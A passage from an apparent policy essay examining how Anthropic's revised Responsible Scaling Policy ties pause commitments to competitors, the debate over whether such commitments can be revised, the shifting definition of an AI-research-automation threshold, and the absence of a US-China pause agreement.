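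The policy now makes some promises depend on competitors as well as on the technology. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the earlier model, in which a worried firm has a reason to slow down only while it is ahead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. In other situations it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but doesn't promise to.

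Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls Anthropic employees calling the original policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Both accounts could be accurate, but a rival deciding whether to rely on such a promise should give more weight to the right to revise it.

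The sign has also been hard to define. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It changed the definition in April and again in July. Two governments that are suspicious of each other will probably find it even harder to define a sign than a company does for its own use.

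These commitments also differ from the deal between A and B in that nobody gives the company anything if the sign doesn't appear. A developer that thinks the danger is small therefore has little reason to commit, whereas B would agree in order to get the concession.

The United States and China don't appear to have announced any deal of this kind. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two governments could use the planned incident channel to report an agreed warning sign, but neither has said publicly that it would pause in response.
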